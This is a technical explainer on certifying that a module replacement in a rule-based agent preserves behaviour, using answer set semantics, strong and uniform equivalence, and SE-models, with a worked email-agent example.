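# Certifying that replacing a module in a rule-based AI agent leaves its behaviour unchanged

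## Why can replacing a module change what an agent does, even when the two modules seem to agree?

A rule-based agent is a program that records its inputs as facts and applies explicit rules to them to draw conclusions, some of which trigger actions. An email agent might record that a message has a flag, apply a few dozen rules about flags, recipients and office hours, and send the message if `send` is among its conclusions.

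People who maintain such agents keep rewriting the rules. Janhunen and Oikarinen, in *Automated Verification of Weak Equivalence within the SMODELS System*, describe how a programmer typically writes a series of gradually improving programs for one problem and has to make sure that each gives the same output as the one before. Heuer (2023), in *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs*, links a growing need for verification tools to the many industrial applications that now run on such rules. Software engineers call a rewrite refactoring when it changes a program's internal structure but not its external behaviour, and the hard part is confirming that the behaviour hasn't changed.

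A module is a set of rules, or another part of the agent, that someone replaces as a unit. Its context is everything else in the agent, including rules and facts added later. Its interface consists of the declared inputs it reads and the declared outputs it provides; everything else in the module is hidden.

In many rule languages, running the old and new modules and seeing that they yield the same conclusions is not enough to show that the replacement will leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, because of the way the rules treat missing information.

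### Default negation and answer sets

A rule such as `send ← approved` means "conclude `send` if `approved` holds". The part left of the arrow is called the head, and the part right of it is the body. A rule with no body, such as `approved`, is called a fact. The statements `send` and `approved` are called atoms.

Rule bodies may also contain default negation. The expression `not flagged` holds when the agent cannot derive `flagged`. This is a weaker condition than knowing the message has no flags, because `not flagged` also holds when the agent has no information about flags. This is convenient for rule authors, who can write "send unless flagged" once and add the grounds for flagging later.

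This convenience makes the reasoning non-monotonic, which means that adding information can invalidate an earlier conclusion. From the single rule `send ← not flagged`, the agent concludes `send`, but it no longer does so once the fact `flagged` is added. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* traces early work on such reasoning to a wish to understand how people use defaults to draw conclusions that new information can force them to retract.

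Default negation also poses a problem of definition. To settle whether `not flagged` holds, one must know everything the rules can derive, and what they can derive depends on which `not` expressions hold. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, broke the circle by guessing first and checking afterwards. Take any set of atoms as a candidate for the agent's complete set of conclusions. Then:

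1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom `a` in the candidate.
2. Delete all `not` expressions from the bodies of the rules that remain.
3. The rules left over, known as the reduct, contain no negation. Start from the facts among them and apply the rules until nothing new appears. The atoms obtained form the least model of the reduct.
4. If the least model is exactly the candidate, the candidate is an answer set, also known as a stable model.

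Gelfond and Lifschitz use a phrase from Moore's work on the logic of belief to describe answer sets as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold". An agent that believes exactly the atoms in the candidate can discard any rule that requires one of them to be absent, and can drop the `not` conditions from the remaining rules because they are already met. If the simplified rules then yield exactly the beliefs the agent started with, those beliefs are stable.

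The program `send ← not flagged` has two atoms, so there are four candidates. For {send}, step 1 deletes nothing because `flagged` is not in the candidate, and step 2 turns the rule into the fact `send`. The least model is {send}, which matches the candidate. For the empty candidate, the reduct is again the fact `send`, whose least model {send} does not match the candidate. For {flagged} and {send, flagged}, step 1 deletes the only rule, so the least model is empty and matches neither candidate. The program's only answer set is therefore {send}.

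Other programs have several answer sets or none. The rules `p ← not q` and `q ← not p` have two, {p} and {q}, while the rule `p ← not p` has none. Gelfond and Lifschitz left such programs outside their semantics. Answer set programming, which grew out of their definition, treats each answer set as one solution to a problem, so a program without answer sets encodes a problem without solutions. This is sensible for a puzzle but more awkward for an agent that has to handle the next email.

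### One replacement, two outcomes

Suppose the email agent contains the following module, M1:

```
send ← not flagged
send ← flagged
```

Nobody would write this in one sitting, but rule sets grow. One person writes the rule for unflagged mail, and another decides a year later that flagged mail may go out too. A maintainer then notices that the message goes out either way and replaces M1 by a module M2 that consists of one fact:

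```
send
```

M2 contains no negation, so its reduct is the same for every candidate and its only answer set is {send}. The table applies the four steps to M1, first alone and then together with a rule introduced in the next paragraphs.

| Candidate | Reduct of M1 alone | Least model | Reduct of M1 with `flagged ← send` | Least model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | `send`; `send ← flagged` | {send} | `send`; `send ← flagged`; `flagged ← send` | {send, flagged} |
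| {send} | `send`; `send ← flagged` | {send} | `send`; `send ← flagged`; `flagged ← send` | {send, flagged} |
| {flagged} | `send ← flagged` | ∅ | `send ← flagged`; `flagged ← send` | ∅ |
| {send, flagged} | `send ← flagged` | ∅ | `send ← flagged`; `flagged ← send` | ∅ |

When M1 is alone, {send} is the only candidate that matches its least model. M1 and M2 therefore have the same answer sets when nothing is added to them. This is called ordinary equivalence (Janhunen and Oikarinen call it weak equivalence).

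Now a record-keeping colleague adds a rule to the context that flags every message the agent sends: `flagged ← send`. With M2 in place, the agent derives `send`, then `flagged`, and the program has the single answer set {send, flagged}. With M1 in place, no candidate in the table matches its least model, so the program has no answer set.

The candidate {send, flagged} fails, although it looks as if it should work. Because it contains `flagged`, step 1 deletes `send ← not flagged`. That leaves `send ← flagged` and `flagged ← send`, and neither can apply until the other has. Under one of the definitions in Lifschitz's review, it must be possible to order the atoms of an answer set so that each has a rule whose positive conditions all come earlier. That is impossible here because `send` would have to come both before and after `flagged`. The smaller candidate {send} fails because it makes `send`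 a fact, and `flagged` then follows, contradicting the guess that `flagged` was absent.

The agent's next action depends on how it draws conclusions from its answer sets. Pearce, Tompits and Woltran (2009), in *Characterising Equilibrium Logic and Nested Logic Programs*, distinguish brave reasoning, which accepts a conclusion that holds in some answer set, from sceptical reasoning, which accepts a conclusion that holds in all of them. With M1 and the record-keeping rule, the program has no answer sets, so a brave agent accepts nothing and stops sending mail. A sceptical agent accepts every atom, because any atom trivially holds in all of zero answer sets. It therefore accepts `send`, but also an atom that stands for deleting the mailbox. If the same program also manages a calendar, the calendar conclusions are affected in the same way, because the program as a whole has no answer sets.

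Eiter, Fink and Woltran (2005), in *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming*, give a similar example. They compare the pair `a ← not b`, `a ← b`, which has the same form as M1, with the pair `a ← not c`, `a ← c`. Each pair alone has the answer set {a}. When `b ← a` is added to each, the second pair has the answer set {a, b} but the first does not. They conclude that simplifying part of a program can be wrong for the program as a whole. This is a particular problem for anyone who optimises a program in advance and adds more rules at run time.

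### Why the case analysis fails

The maintainer's argument was, in effect, a proof by cases. The message is either flagged or not, and the agent sends it in both cases. This proof is sound in classical logic. If we read the rules as implications, (¬flagged → send) ∧ (flagged → send) is true in exactly the same situations as send.

M1 and M2 have the same answer sets and are classically equivalent, yet they can still produce different answer sets when the same rules are added to both. This difference is harder to detect than in the pairs given by Janhunen and Oikarinen, which each meet only one of the two conditions. The program `a ← not b` and the fact `a` share the answer set {a} but are not classically equivalent, and adding the fact `b` to both gives them different answer sets. The fact `a` and the rule `a ← not a` are classically equivalent, but the fact has the answer set {a} and the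 rule has none.

The proof by cases relies on the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", which does not hold for default negation. The logic of here-and-there makes this precise by evaluating formulas in two worlds, "here" and "there", each with its own set of true atoms. Every atom true here is also true there. One can think of "there" as the candidate set of conclusions and "here" as the part of it that the rules have established so far. The formula "not p" is true here only if p is true in neither world. Pearce and colleagues point out that "p or not p" therefore fails when p is true there but not here.

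`flagged` is in this position when we test the candidate {send, flagged}. The candidate contains `flagged`, which rules out `send ← not flagged`, but nothing has derived `flagged` yet, so `send ← flagged` cannot apply either. The maintainer's proof covered the other two cases but missed this one.

*Here and There with Arithmetic* (2021) places the logic of here-and-there between intuitionistic and classical logic. It starts from intuitionistic logic, which lacks excluded middle, and adds that law to obtain classical logic or a weaker axiom to obtain here-and-there. According to *Deductive Systems for Logic Programs with Counting* (2025), a proof system that guarantees safe replacement in every context cannot allow classical propositional logic without restriction, but it can keep excluded middle for formulas that contain none of the program's own predicates, such as comparisons between numbers.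 A maintainer may therefore merge a rule for attachments above 10 megabytes with an otherwise identical rule for attachments of 10 megabytes or less, because no rule elsewhere in the agent can derive that one number exceeds another. This reasoning does not extend to a pair of rules for flagged and unflagged messages, because other rules can change whether a message counts as flagged.

Rules without default negation do not cause this problem. They are monotonic, and Janhunen and Oikarinen note that adding rules to a negation-free program can only enlarge its least model. If two negation-free modules are logically equivalent and the same negation-free context is added to both, the enlarged programs are still true in the same situations. They therefore have the same least model, and the modules are interchangeable. This also holds when the context contains default negation, because the reduct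 leaves the two modules unchanged and simplifies the context identically in both programs. Accordingly, Eiter and colleagues find that comparing classical models is enough for negation-free programs. In the email agent, the `not` inside M1 causes the failure, as the record-keeping rule contains no negation.

Even with monotonic rules, two modules can agree when run alone without being logically equivalent. The module `send ← approved` and an empty module both yield no conclusions by themselves. If the fact `approved` is added to each, only the first yields `send`.

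In mathematics, a congruence is an equivalence that still holds for the whole when a part is replaced with an equivalent one. Ordinary equivalence between programs is not a congruence, but strong equivalence is, so it lets one prove a local change correct without considering the whole program (Turner 2003, *Strong Equivalence Made Easy*).

### What "behaviour" covers

So far behaviour has meant answer sets, but it can be defined in other ways. *Improving Prolog Programs*, by Serebrenik, Schrijvers and Demoen, concerns Prolog, an older logic programming language. It counts computed answers, termination and side effects such as input and output as behaviour, and adds that some applications may also need to include efficiency or memory use. Whether a rewrite preserves behaviour depends on which of these are included. For an agent, behaviour should also include actions. Two versions of an agent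 may reach different conclusions and still take the same actions, if the conclusions that differ never trigger an action. When actions take place over time, their order may matter as well.

A small program that finds prime numbers shows how far these readings can differ. *External Behavior of a Logic Program and Verification of Refactoring* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) starts with a version that defines a number as composite if it is a product of two integers greater than 1, and as prime if it lies between *a* and *b* and is not composite. The grounder, the tool that replaces variables with concrete values before solving, rejects this version as unsafe because nothing limits the range of the two factors. In a second version, both factors run from 2 to *b*, and the grounder accepts it. A third version improves performance by limiting one factor to at most the square root of *b*.

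For *a* = 10 and *b* = 15, all three versions define the same primes, 11 and 13. They differ in which numbers they define as composite. The version where both factors run to 15 derives 225 as composite, and the faster version does not. Fandinno and colleagues do not count this as a difference in behaviour, because `composite` is auxiliary and only `prime` is an output. The rules do not mark that distinction, so someone has to declare which predicates are inputs, which are outputs and which inputs the program is meant for. In their account, external behaviour exists only relative to such a declaration. By that standard the three programs are equivalent, although standard tools cannot run one of them.

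A certificate here is evidence of unchanged behaviour, such as a proof, that someone can check separately from the tool that produced it. It must specify which properties and contexts it covers. For example, a valid certificate that the three prime programs define the same primes gives no assurance about running time, or about whether a program runs at all. Similarly, there is a short proof that the email modules M1 and M2 have the same answer sets, but it does not establish that they are interchangeable in every agent, and they are not interchangeable in one that contains `flagged ← send`.

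### Agreement, correctness and testing

Proving that two modules agree does not show that either is correct. If M1 should never have sent flagged mail, a module that reproduces its behaviour will make the same mistake. Two modules can also satisfy the same specification and still disagree with each other. For example, M1 and the lone rule `send ← not flagged` both meet the requirement that every unflagged message goes out, but given the fact `flagged`, M1 yields `send` and the lone rule does not. Fandinno and colleagues use separate tools for the two tasks. ANTHEM-P2P checks whether two programs have the same external behaviour, while ANTHEM, the older system it is built on, checks a program against a specification.

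A proof of agreement can also vary in scope, covering either every program or a single change. *Towards Trustworthy Refactoring in Erlang* (2016), which concerns a general-purpose programming language, distinguishes proving that a refactoring rule preserves behaviour in every program it is applied to from proving that a particular piece of code is equivalent before and after one application. Its proof system cannot settle every refactoring rule, so the second kind of proof serves as a fallback. The email example shows why this is useful. Replacing `a ← not b` and `a ← b` by `a` is unsound as a general rule, but it is harmless in a particular agent where no chain of rules leads from `send` back to `flagged`, because the other rules settle `flagged` before `send` is considered.

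Testing means running both modules on chosen inputs and comparing the results. One disagreement refutes equivalence, but the modules may still differ on untried inputs even if they agree on a sample. The prime programs accept infinitely many pairs *a* and *b*, so testing can't cover them all. M1's only declared input is `flagged`, so a tester can try every case. Both modules yield {send} without the fact and {send, flagged} with it. This amounts to a proof of equivalence for any agent that supplies `flagged` purely as a fact. But it misses the failure, which appears only when the context derives `flagged` from the module's own output.

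## When can one rule set replace another in every context?

M1 and M2 agree whenever `flagged` is given as a plain fact, but they disagree once the context contains `flagged ← send`. A maintainer rarely knows what rules colleagues will add next year, so a useful guarantee has to cover every possible addition. *Strongly equivalent logic programs* (Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde, 2001) defines such a guarantee. Two programs P and Q are strongly equivalent if, for every program R, the ​programs P ∪ R and Q ∪ R have the same answer sets, where P ∪ R contains all the rules of P and R. R is the context, a term that *Strong Equivalence in Answer Set Programming with Constraints* (2025) also uses in a setting with numeric constraints.

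R may be empty, so strongly equivalent programs are also equivalent in the ordinary sense. The reverse fails, as M1 and M2 show.

One context in which the two modules behave differently is enough to refute strong equivalence. Proving it by checking each context R would take infinitely many checks, because R can have any size and can contain atoms that occur in neither module. Lifschitz and colleagues showed that two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in the logic of here-and-there, which can be checked in finitely many steps for modules with finitely many atoms.

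### Two worlds and three statuses

An interpretation in this logic is a pair of sets, the atoms true "here" and the atoms true "there", where the first is a subset of the second. Cabalar, in *Alternative Characterizations for Strong Equivalence of Logic Programs*, reads the "there" set as the atoms an agent has assumed and the "here" set as those it has proved. Each atom is then either proved, assumed but not proved, or not assumed.

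Pearce and colleagues define "and" and "or" within each world as in classical logic. A rule is true in the "here" world unless its body is true and its head is false in at least one of the two worlds. A pair is a model of a program if every rule of the program is true in the "here" world.

The two modules differ in here-and-there logic because the pair in which `send` and `flagged` are both assumed and neither is proved is a model of M1 but not of M2. The pair satisfies `send ← not flagged` because assuming `flagged` makes `not flagged` false in both worlds. It also satisfies `send ← flagged`, whose body is false in the world "here" and whose body and head are both true in the world "there". It is not a model of M2 because M2 requires `send` to be proved.

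Osorio, Navarro and Arrazola, in *Applications of Intuitionistic Logic in Answer Set Programming*, do the same calculation with numbers. They use a three-valued logic due to Gödel, in which a proved atom has the value 2, an assumed atom 1 and any other atom 0. A rule has the value 2 if the value of its head is at least that of its body, and otherwise it has the value of its head. Two programs are strongly equivalent if every assignment that gives all the rules of one program the value 2 does the same for the other. When `send` and `flagged` are both 1, `not flagged` is 0, so both rules of M1 have the value 2, but the fact `send` has the value 1.

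Although proof by cases failed for M1, a maintainer can still use a restricted form of it. *Characterization of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs in Intermediate Logics* identifies the weakest logic between intuitionistic and classical logic in which strongly equivalent programs are logically equivalent. This logic is intuitionistic logic plus the axiom "not A or not not A", so splitting the cases into `not flagged` and `not not flagged` is sound. In rule languages that allow double negation, `not not flagged` holds whenever `flagged` is assumed, even if nothing has derived it. If the second rule of M1 had been `send ← not not flagged`, replacing the module with the fact `send` would have been safe. With the record-keeping rule added, the candidate {send, flagged} would turn that second rule into the fact `send`, from which `flagged` follows, just as with M2.

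### SE-models of the two email modules

Turner restated the test using only the reduct. A set of atoms satisfies a rule if it contains the head whenever it meets the body, and it is a model of a program if it satisfies every rule. Now take two sets of atoms X and Y with X ⊆ Y. The pair (X, Y) is an SE-model of a program P if

1. Y is a model of P, and
2. X is a model of the reduct of P by Y.

"SE" is short for strong equivalence. Turner proved that two programs are strongly equivalent if and only if they have the same SE-models. For the rules in the email agent, SE-models are exactly the models of here-and-there logic, with X as the proved atoms and Y as the assumed ones. Turner's version is easier to apply by hand because it needs only the definition of an answer set, but here-and-there logic comes with deduction rules.

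Two atoms give nine pairs, since each atom can be in both sets, in Y only, or in neither. The table below covers all nine by going through the four possible sets Y.

| Y | Is Y a model? | Reduct of M1 by Y | X that satisfy it | Reduct of M2 by Y | X that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | of neither module | – | – | – | – |
| {flagged} | of neither module | – | – | – | – |
| {send} | of both modules | `send`; `send ← flagged` | {send} | `send` | {send} |
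| {send, flagged} | of both modules | `send ← flagged` | ∅, {send}, {send, flagged} | `send` | {send}, {send, flagged} |

M1 therefore has four SE-models:

- ({send}, {send})
- (∅, {send, flagged})
- ({send}, {send, flagged})
- ({send, flagged}, {send, flagged})

M2 has all of these except (∅, {send, flagged}). That one pair is the whole difference between the modules.

The table leaves out atoms such as `approved` that might occur in the context but occur in neither module. Eiter and colleagues make the same simplification, and one of their examples shows why it loses nothing. They compute the SE-models of `a ← not b`, `a ← b`, which is M1 with its atoms renamed, over a, b and an unused atom c. Without c, the fact `a` would lack one of these pairs, (∅, {a, b}). With c, it lacks three: (∅, {a, b}), (∅, {a, b, c}) and ({c}, {a, b, c}). These are copies of the same pair, with c not assumed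 in the first, assumed but not proved in the second, and proved in the third. An atom that occurs in neither program copies every pair in this way for both programs, so it can't create or hide a difference.

### Why equal SE-models settle every context

Turner's proof that equal SE-models guarantee strong equivalence rests on two observations.

For rules with one atom in the head, the least model of a reduct is the smallest set of atoms that satisfies it. So Y is an answer set of a program when Y satisfies the program's reduct with respect to Y and no proper subset of Y does. Equivalently, (Y, Y) is an SE-model and no pair (X, Y) with X a proper subset of Y is one. The only SE-model of M1 ending in {send} is ({send}, {send}), so {send} is an answer set. M1 has three SE-models ending in {send, flagged}, including some with a smaller first set, so {send, flagged} is not an answer set.

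The other observation is that adding rules to a module can remove SE-models but never create new ones. Both conditions in the definition of an SE-model can be checked one rule at a time, so when a module P is placed in a context R, the SE-models of P ∪ R are exactly the pairs that are SE-models of both P and R. If P and Q have the same SE-models, then so do P ∪ R and Q ∪ R. Their answer sets are therefore also the same, because SE-models determine answer sets. This holds for any R, whatever its size or content.

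This explains the failure in the email agent. With M2 alone, {send, flagged} is not an answer set because the pair ({send}, {send, flagged}) blocks it. Adding the rule `flagged ← send` removes that pair, since {send} violates the rule. No other pair blocks {send, flagged}, so it becomes an answer set. The rule removes the same pair from M1's list, but M1 also has (∅, {send, flagged}). The empty set satisfies the rule, so this pair remains and still blocks {send, flagged}.

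Ordinary equivalence compares only the final answer sets, so it can miss differences that appear when new rules are added. Cabalar remarks that a test for strong equivalence should also compare the non-minimal models involved in selecting those answer sets. A non-minimal model that doesn't affect the current answer sets can affect them once a new rule eliminates other models.

### Turning a difference into a context

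Turner also proved the converse, that if two programs have different SE-models, they have different answer sets in some context. Given an SE-model (X, Y) of P that is not an SE-model of Q, the proof constructs such a context explicitly.

If Y is not a model of Q, we can add every atom of Y as a fact to both P and Q. Y is then an answer set of the enlarged P, because no smaller set contains all the facts. It is not an answer set of the enlarged Q, because it violates a rule of Q.

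If Y is a model of Q, the context has two parts:

- every atom of X, as a fact
- the rule A ← B for all atoms A and B that are in Y but not in X

With these rules, deriving any one atom of Y outside X derives all the others. Suppose a subset Z of Y satisfies the reduct of the enlarged Q. Z contains X, because the atoms of X are facts, but it can't equal X, because X does not satisfy the reduct of Q. So Z contains at least one more atom of Y, and the added rules derive the rest. Z therefore equals Y, so Y is an answer set of the enlarged Q. X satisfies the reduct of P, and it satisfies the added rules because it contains none of the atoms they link. Since X is a proper subset of Y, Y is not an answer set of the enlarged P.

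For the email modules, P is M1, Q is M2, X is empty and Y is {send, flagged}. Y is a model of M2, so the second construction applies. It adds no facts, only the rules `flagged ← send` and `send ← flagged`, plus two trivial ones that derive an atom from itself. M1 already contains `send ← flagged`, and in M2 that rule has no effect because `send` is a fact. Only `flagged ← send` is needed, which is the rule the record-keeping colleague wrote.

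The simpler construction applies to the rule `send ← not flagged` and the fact `send`. The pair ({flagged}, {flagged}) is an SE-model of the rule but not of the fact, because {flagged} is not a model of the fact. The construction therefore adds the fact `flagged`, which is already known to separate the two programs. Osorio and colleagues separate them with the equivalent of `flagged ← send`, which corresponds to another differing pair, (∅, {send, flagged}). Two programs can differ in several unrelated ways, so a maintainer who rules out one separating context may still run into another.

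If two modules behave differently in any context, they also behave differently in one that contains only facts and one-condition rules, with no default negation. Banning `not` or long rule bodies from the rest of the agent therefore doesn't make a replacement safer. If the rest of the agent can contain only facts, the modules need only satisfy a weaker condition, uniform equivalence.

### Replacements that pass

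Some rule languages allow a disjunction in the head. The rule `send ∨ hold` means that the agent must either send the message or hold it for review. Its reduct may have several minimal models, and a candidate is an answer set if it is one of them. Eiter and colleagues give an example of strong equivalence that, in the terms of the email agent, compares this module with the following one:

```
send ∨ hold
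send ← not hold
```

Someone may have added the second rule for clarity, and a maintainer now wants to delete it. The empty set is not a model of either module, so three sets Y remain to check.

For Y = {send}, the reduct of the longer module is `send ∨ hold` together with the fact `send`, and the only X that satisfies it is {send}. The same is true of the shorter module. For Y = {hold} and Y = {send, hold}, the reduct drops the second rule, which leaves the shorter module, so both modules give the same results. Only {hold} satisfies the reduct when Y = {hold}, while {send}, {hold} and {send, hold} all satisfy it when Y = {send, hold}. Both modules therefore have the same five SE-models, and the maintainer can delete the second rule whatever other rules the agent contains.

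One can also prove this by deriving each module's rules from the other's. *Here and There with Arithmetic* extends this method to rules with integer operations. The longer module contains the shorter one, so the shorter module's rules follow immediately. To derive the longer module's rules from the shorter one's, we assume `not hold`. The disjunction gives `send` or `hold`, and the assumption excludes `hold`, so `send` follows. This proof is valid, unlike the one for M1, because its case split comes from a rule of the module rather than from excluded middle.

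A similar rewrite, replacing `send ∨ hold` with the two rules `send ← not hold` and `hold ← not send`, does not preserve behaviour in every context. On their own, both versions have the answer sets {send} and {hold}. But only the two-rule version has the SE-model (∅, {send, hold}), which the recipe turns into the context `send ← hold`, `hold ← send`. In that context, the agent has the answer set {send, hold} with the disjunction and no answer set with the two rules.

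Turner shows that no program without disjunctive heads can replace the disjunction `send ∨ hold` in every context. The reduct of such a program by {send, hold} contains neither disjunction nor negation, and if two sets of atoms satisfy rules of that kind, so does their intersection. The sets {send} and {hold} both satisfy the disjunction, but their intersection, the empty set, does not.

The disjunction and the two rules become strongly equivalent when the constraint `← send, hold` is added to each. A constraint is a rule with no head, and this one excludes every answer set in which the agent both sends and holds the message. The two versions differed only in pairs that end in {send, hold}, and the constraint removes all of those. A replacement can therefore fail the check for a small module but pass for a larger one that includes a neighbouring rule, so a failed check is worth repeating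 with more of the agent inside the module. Turner also proves that, when the two rules and the constraint are present, replacing `not send` with `hold` in any other rule of the agent leaves the whole strongly equivalent to what it was.

For very small changes, checking the text of the rules is enough. Lin and Chen, in *Discovering Classes of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs*, used a computer to search for the exact conditions under which one can drop a rule, or replace one or two rules with a single one. A rule can be safely deleted from any program exactly when one of its positive conditions also appears in its head or behind a `not` in its body. For example, `send ← send, approved` and `send ← flagged, not flagged` can both be deleted. The rule `send ← not send` cannot, because it is strongly equivalent to the constraint `← not send`, which derives nothing, but it excludes every answer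 set without `send`.

### The cost of checking

The obvious method is to list all the pairs, but n atoms give 3ⁿ pairs, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 atoms. Several groups showed independently that deciding strong equivalence is coNP-complete for rules without variables. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly, and it is coNP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. Here the evidence is a pair (X, Y) that is an SE-model of one program but not of the other.

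A failed replacement is therefore easy to document, because anyone can quickly check the differing pair and turn it into a context where the two rule sets behave differently. Successful replacements have no such quickly checkable evidence in general, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A certificate of strong equivalence may have to be a long proof, and in the worst case the time to find one grows exponentially with the number of atoms.

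Many practical cases should be easier than the worst case, because the question translates into ordinary propositional logic, for which fast solvers exist. In the translation that Lin and Chen use, each atom p gets a twin p′. Read p as "p is in X" and p′ as "p is in Y", and assume that p implies p′. Every rule becomes two implications, one for each set, and both use the twins for atoms under `not`. M1 turns into four implications:

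- ¬flagged′ → send
- ¬flagged′ → send′
- flagged → send
- flagged′ → send′

M2 translates to send ∧ send′. A solver then searches for truth values that satisfy one module's translation but not the other's. If it finds none, the modules are strongly equivalent. For M1 and M2, it finds that making send and flagged false and send′ and flagged′ true satisfies only one translation. This assignment is again the pair (∅, {send, flagged}).

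Quantifying over all contexts makes the problem easier. Pearce and colleagues show that for programs with disjunctive heads, ordinary equivalence is complete for Π₂ᴾ, a class that complexity theorists believe to be harder than coNP. Ordinary equivalence is harder to refute because it requires finding an answer set of one program that the other lacks, and confirming that a set is an answer set takes a further search to rule out every smaller set. Strong equivalence can be refuted with a single pair, without checking that anything is minimal.

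Variables make this harder. A rule that covers every message and every recipient stands for one propositional rule per combination, so an agent with 50 messages and 200 recipients needs 10,000 copies of it. If the domain is unbounded, no finite list of copies exists, so people use theorem provers.

### Harmless rewrites that fail

The main complaint about strong equivalence is that it rules out too much. Eiter and colleagues call it "a very restrictive concept", and everyday refactoring bears them out. Suppose a module contains the single rule `send ← approved, internal`. A maintainer who wants to reuse the condition gives it a name:

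```
cleared ← approved, internal
send ← cleared
```

Few reviewers would object to the replacement, but the new module is not strongly equivalent to the old one. The pair ({cleared}, {cleared}) is an SE-model of the old rule but not of the new pair of rules, and the context it produces is the fact `cleared`. With that fact added, the new module sends the message and the old one does not. The test fails even if no context uses `cleared`, because it compares whole answer sets, and given `approved` and `internal`, only the new module's answer set contains `cleared`.

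This happens with almost every auxiliary atom. Atoms that are absent from a program do not affect whether a pair is an SE-model of it. A module with `cleared` can therefore match one without it only if `cleared` does not affect the first module's SE-models either, and then the rules for `cleared` would have no effect. The faster prime-number program fails for a related reason, because a context could contain a rule that depends on whether 225 is composite.

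Other harmless rewrites fail the test for strong equivalence because the two rule sets behave differently only when combined with rules the agent will never contain. The test ignores facts about a particular agent, such as that nothing in it leads from `send` back to `flagged`.

The usual reply is that when a maintainer knows nothing about the context, no test more permissive than comparing SE-models is safe. If a test accepts two modules with different SE-models, Turner's construction produces a context of facts and one-condition rules in which the modules have different answer sets, so the replacement can change behaviour. The reply is strongest where outsiders add rules freely, for instance when a company publishes a module as a library or an agent receives new rules while it runs. Someone could sensibly add a rule like `flagged ← send` without consulting anyone.

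The argument for considering every context is much weaker for auxiliary atoms, because the maintainer usually knows that no other module uses `cleared`. Osorio and colleagues build this knowledge into their definition by dividing atoms into user atoms, which anyone may use in rules, and reserved atoms, which serve only for internal transformations. A simple relation must make it possible to recover the original program's answer sets from those of the rewritten program in every context. Contexts may have any form but can't contain reserved atoms. This definition allows programs with deeply nested conditions to be rewritten into plain disjunctive rules with the help of new atoms, which strong equivalence would forbid.

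The division must also hold in the running agent. If a colleague later writes a rule with `cleared` in its head, the proof no longer applies, and inspecting the two modules won't show that. A maintainer who relies on reserved atoms therefore needs a mechanism to protect them, such as a loader that renames hidden atoms or rejects outside rules that contain them.

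## Which weaker tests are enough when the context is limited?

A loader that keeps outside rules away from `cleared` limits what the context can contain, so a maintainer can use a weaker test than strong equivalence and accept more replacements. Uniform equivalence is enough if the context adds only facts, and relativised equivalence is enough if it uses only certain atoms. The maintainer can also ignore hidden atoms when comparing answer sets, which is called projection. These options can be combined.

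Pearce and Valverde observed that varying the logical form of the added rules yields only two notions of equivalence, uniform and strong, so no other restriction on form gives a different test. Eiter and colleagues showed that this still holds when the atoms in those rules are also limited.

### Adding only facts

Two programs P and Q are uniformly equivalent if P ∪ F and Q ∪ F have the same answer sets for every set of facts F. This test suits the common case where someone writes general rules once and each run supplies its own facts, such as those about today's messages.

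SE-models, the pairs (X, Y) that determine strong equivalence, also determine equivalence when the context can only add facts, but fewer of them matter. If X is a proper subset of Y, the pair (X, Y) blocks Y from being an answer set. Adding facts from Y removes the pair only if one of those facts lies outside X. So if the pair remains, every SE-model (X′, Y) where X′ contains X also remains. For each Y, it is therefore enough to track the blocking pairs whose X is maximal.

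Eiter and colleagues therefore define a UE-model of a program ("UE" for uniform equivalence) as an SE-model (X, Y) in which either X equals Y or the program has no SE-model (X′, Y) with X′ strictly between X and Y. They prove that two programs, at least one of them finite, are uniformly equivalent exactly when they have the same UE-models.

For the email modules, the calculation starts from the SE-models already found:

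| Y | First sets X in SE-models of M1 | In UE-models of M1 | First sets X in SE-models of M2 | In UE-models of M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {send} | {send} | {send} | {send} | {send} |
| {send, flagged} | ∅, {send}, {send, flagged} | {send}, {send, flagged} | {send}, {send, flagged} | {send}, {send, flagged} |

The empty set is excluded for M1 because {send} lies between it and {send, flagged}. That was the only difference between the modules, so M1 and M2 are uniformly equivalent but not strongly equivalent. The record-keeping rule removes the larger blocker and leaves the smaller one, which no set of facts can do.

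UE-models can also be used to find redundant rules. If every UE-model of a finite program satisfies a rule, adding that rule preserves uniform equivalence. Every UE-model of M1 has `send` in its first set, so the maintainer could add the fact `send` to M1 and then delete the two original rules. The conclusion of the proof by cases that failed earlier is therefore safe here, but classical reasoning is not safe in general. The rule `send ← not send` classically implies `send`, but its UE-model (∅, {send}) does not satisfy the fact `send`, and the rule has no answer set.

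The disjunction `send ∨ hold` and the two rules `send ← not hold` and `hold ← not send` are also uniformly equivalent, because they too differed only in a pair whose first set is empty. This is an instance of a general rewrite that replaces a disjunctive rule with one rule for each atom in its head and moves the other head atoms into the body behind `not`. Eiter and colleagues prove that the rewrite preserves uniform equivalence for head-cycle-free programs, in which no loop of positive conditions passes through two atoms of the same head. The rules `send ← hold` and `hold ← send`, which separated the two versions earlier, form such a loop, so the rewrite is unsafe in a module that contains them.

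The requirement that one program be finite can matter for rules over numbers, which may stand for infinitely many propositional rules. Suppose one program contains every atom a₁, a₂, a₃, … as a fact, and the other contains the rules `aᵢ ← not aᵢ` and `aᵢ ← aᵢ₊₁` for every i. Let Y be the set of all these atoms. The only SE-model of the first program is (Y, Y). The second also has an SE-model (X, Y) with X = {a₁, …, aᵢ} for every i, but none of these sets is maximal because the next one is always larger. The programs therefore have the same UE-models, although the first has an answer set and the second has none. Eiter and colleagues show that no other way of selecting SE-models works for all infinite programs. They give a condition that does work, which requires the programs to have the same SE-models of the form (Y, Y). It also requires that whenever either program has an SE-model (X, Y)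 with X a proper subset of Y, the other has some SE-model (X′, Y) in which X′ contains X and is still a proper subset of Y.

### Limiting the atoms

Relativised equivalence restricts the context to a set A of atoms. Two programs are strongly equivalent relative to A if adding the same rules to both, using only atoms in A, always gives the same answer sets. They are uniformly equivalent relative to A if this holds when only facts from A are added. Both notions reduce to ordinary equivalence when A is empty, and to unrestricted strong and uniform equivalence, respectively, when A contains every atom in the two programs.

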